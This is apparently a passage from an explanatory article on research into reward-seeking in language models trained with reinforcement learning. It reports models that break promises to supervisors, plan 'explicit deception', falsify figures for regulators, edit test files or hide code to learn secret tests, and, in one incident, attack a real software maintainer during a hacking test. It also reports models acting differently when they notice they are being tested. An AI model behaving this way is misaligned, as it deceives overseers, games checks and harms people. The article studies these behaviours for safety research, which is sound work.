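The researchers then tested o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used four copies saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained o3's capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the copies favored the grader more strongly as training went on, whether the documents described a conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or invented EU regulations. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the copies' preference between them changed much less, so the later copies hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever they read. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on two of the other main sets.

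In a more serious experiment, the documents set honesty against finishing a task. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each then received a coding job in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

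| Saved copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The odds are the chance of breaking the promise divided by the chance of keeping it. For the late copy they are 0.87/0.13, or 6.7, under one belief and 0.09/0.91, or 0.1, under the other. Højmark and colleagues use the logarithm of this ratio to compare coding styles, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't get much closer to that limit. In another task, which let the model falsify figures in a report to regulators, the difference between beliefs was again small for the early copy and large for the late one.

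Before reading any documents, the late copy broke the promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewards finishing. Believing that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the job finished. With that belief, it kept its word 91% of the time, so a tester who saw only those runs might have called it honest.

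In one transcript, the late copy recalled that the leadership counts a broken commitment as a failure. It then noted that the grader runs the tests, called its own plan "explicit deception" and carried it out. The model knew what its developers wanted and pursued something else. In some of the 87% of runs, though, the model may not have recalled what the leadership wanted. In a transcript from a coding-style task, it recalled only the grader's preference, and Højmark and colleagues report that on some tasks models often failed to recall the instilled facts.

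Højmark and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, and the tasks were mostly short and simple. Something they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, might influence the model more than the grader does. Training on the documents also creates a new model, which may differ from the original in more than its beliefs. Some sets of documents may have been more convincing than others, though this can't explain why the same documents had a greater effect later in training. The method needed so much adjustment that finding no effect in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work. More capable models might also notice that somebody had planted a belief.

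Some of the supporting evidence comes from models that other people trained. The safety organisation Redwood Research supplied a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that one method.

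Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which probes showed that the model represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on. This difference grew during training. When Anthropic steered the model against its representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward. These findings make it harder to dismiss the o3 results as a quirk of planted beliefs or of an older model, although a model can represent the grader without preferring it to the user.

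### Why varied training may spread reward-seeking

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains how a process like natural selection could produce a reward-seeker, even though no developer sets out to make one. A pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and patterns that were already common have a head start.

Developers can already forecast simple traits this way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasts based on how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how far above average the attempts containing it score. In each training batch, the logarithm of the behaviour's weight grows in proportion to that advantage. If the advantage adds 0.01 to the log-odds per batch, a behaviour that starts in 1% of attempts will reach 50% after about 460 batches. One that starts in 0.1% will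 take about 690, which is only 50% longer even though it starts out ten times rarer. Beam's developers used their forecasts to suppress formulaic answers and needless formatting, which are much easier to recognise than a motive.

A reward-seeking model has to compete with a model that learns each task on its own terms. In *Physics of RL*, an online post with a simple mathematical treatment of this competition, the average reward on a task is

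*R* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *l*

where *p* is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, *s* is the average reward of those attempts and *l* is the average reward of the others. If *s* is greater than *l*, training raises *p*. But *l* also rises as the model learns what works on that particular task, and if it catches up early enough, reward-seeking stays rare.

Training on more kinds of task can favor thinking about the grader over learning each task's quirks. Asking "what will the grader check?" may help with programming, translation and bookkeeping alike, whereas knowing the quirks of one programming exercise helps with little else. If developers run 10,000 practice attempts, the model gets 1,000 attempts to learn the quirks of each task when there are ten kinds, but only ten when there are 1,000. Thinking about the grader can improve with all 10,000 attempts in both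 cases. In the post's simulations, even a very rare tendency to think about reward prevails if the training is varied enough, and each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor.

*Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that what a model learns about a task on its own terms doesn't help it when it reasons about reward. In the comments, a reader points out that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. Working out what the user wants does too, so varied training should also favour that skill. The approval target has an advantage over it mainly where graders make mistakes that a model can predict.

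A more general theory followed in December. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more common during training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training set-ups. The theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The prediction fits the growth in o3, but one training run can't show that variety was the cause. To find out, developers would have to train copies of a model on different numbers of task types with the same computing power, then give each copy the test with opposite beliefs.

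Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is probably not special, because other motives could earn equally high scores. The essay calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting is one reason for hope. Developers tell the model during training that a particular shortcut is allowed, so an obedient model can take it and get the high score without learning to disobey. Højmark and colleagues agree that this helps but warn that it can still leave a model with bad habits elsewhere.

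### What models admit and what they do

Outside these experiments, people usually have only a model's misbehaviour and its answers when asked about it afterwards. The evaluation organisation METR described such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by Sydney Von Arx, Lawrence Chan and Beth Barnes. Leading models at the time raised their scores by exploiting weaknesses in how researchers had set up or scored the tasks. When asked separately, the models recognised that users would not want this.

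The problem persists in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

The UK government's AI Security Institute described a more serious incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In July, during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its usual safeguards against hacking. The institute reported no resulting harm.

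To test whether the model had attacked because it took the maintainer for part of the exercise, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. If the model believed what it was told about the target, misjudgement can't be the main explanation for the attacks.

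These admissions don't show which of the remaining causes explains the model's behaviour. A model could give the same answer afterwards whether it had overlooked the maintainer while working on the task or had knowingly put the task first. As with the walls in the grid game, the question itself may prompt a judgement that the model never made while acting. To distinguish the causes, a researcher could replay the scenario with a reminder of the likely harm just before each decision, and separately change what the model believes the exercise rewards.

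But cheating rates vary widely between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the results of its own safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Across 25 scenarios that gave AI agents a chance to cheat, the rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. Even if reinforcement learning pushes models towards cheating, developers can evidently build capable agents that rarely cheat in tests like these.

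Gray Swan's tracker measures what models do, not what they know, so a high rate of bad behaviour could mean that the models misjudged what people wanted, knew it but didn't use that knowledge, or had a different aim. A low rate is ambiguous too. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of behavioural alignment tests. In the UK institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested.

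The late copy of o3 kept its promise in 91% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A researcher could test whether the behavior of an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time also depends on its beliefs about the grader. The researcher would train one copy to believe that the grader rewards cheating and that users hate cheating, and another to believe the reverse. If both copies still cheat in about 1% of runs, and the researcher has confirmed that they recall the new beliefs while they work, then the agent's good conduct probably doesn't depend on what it expects the grader to reward.
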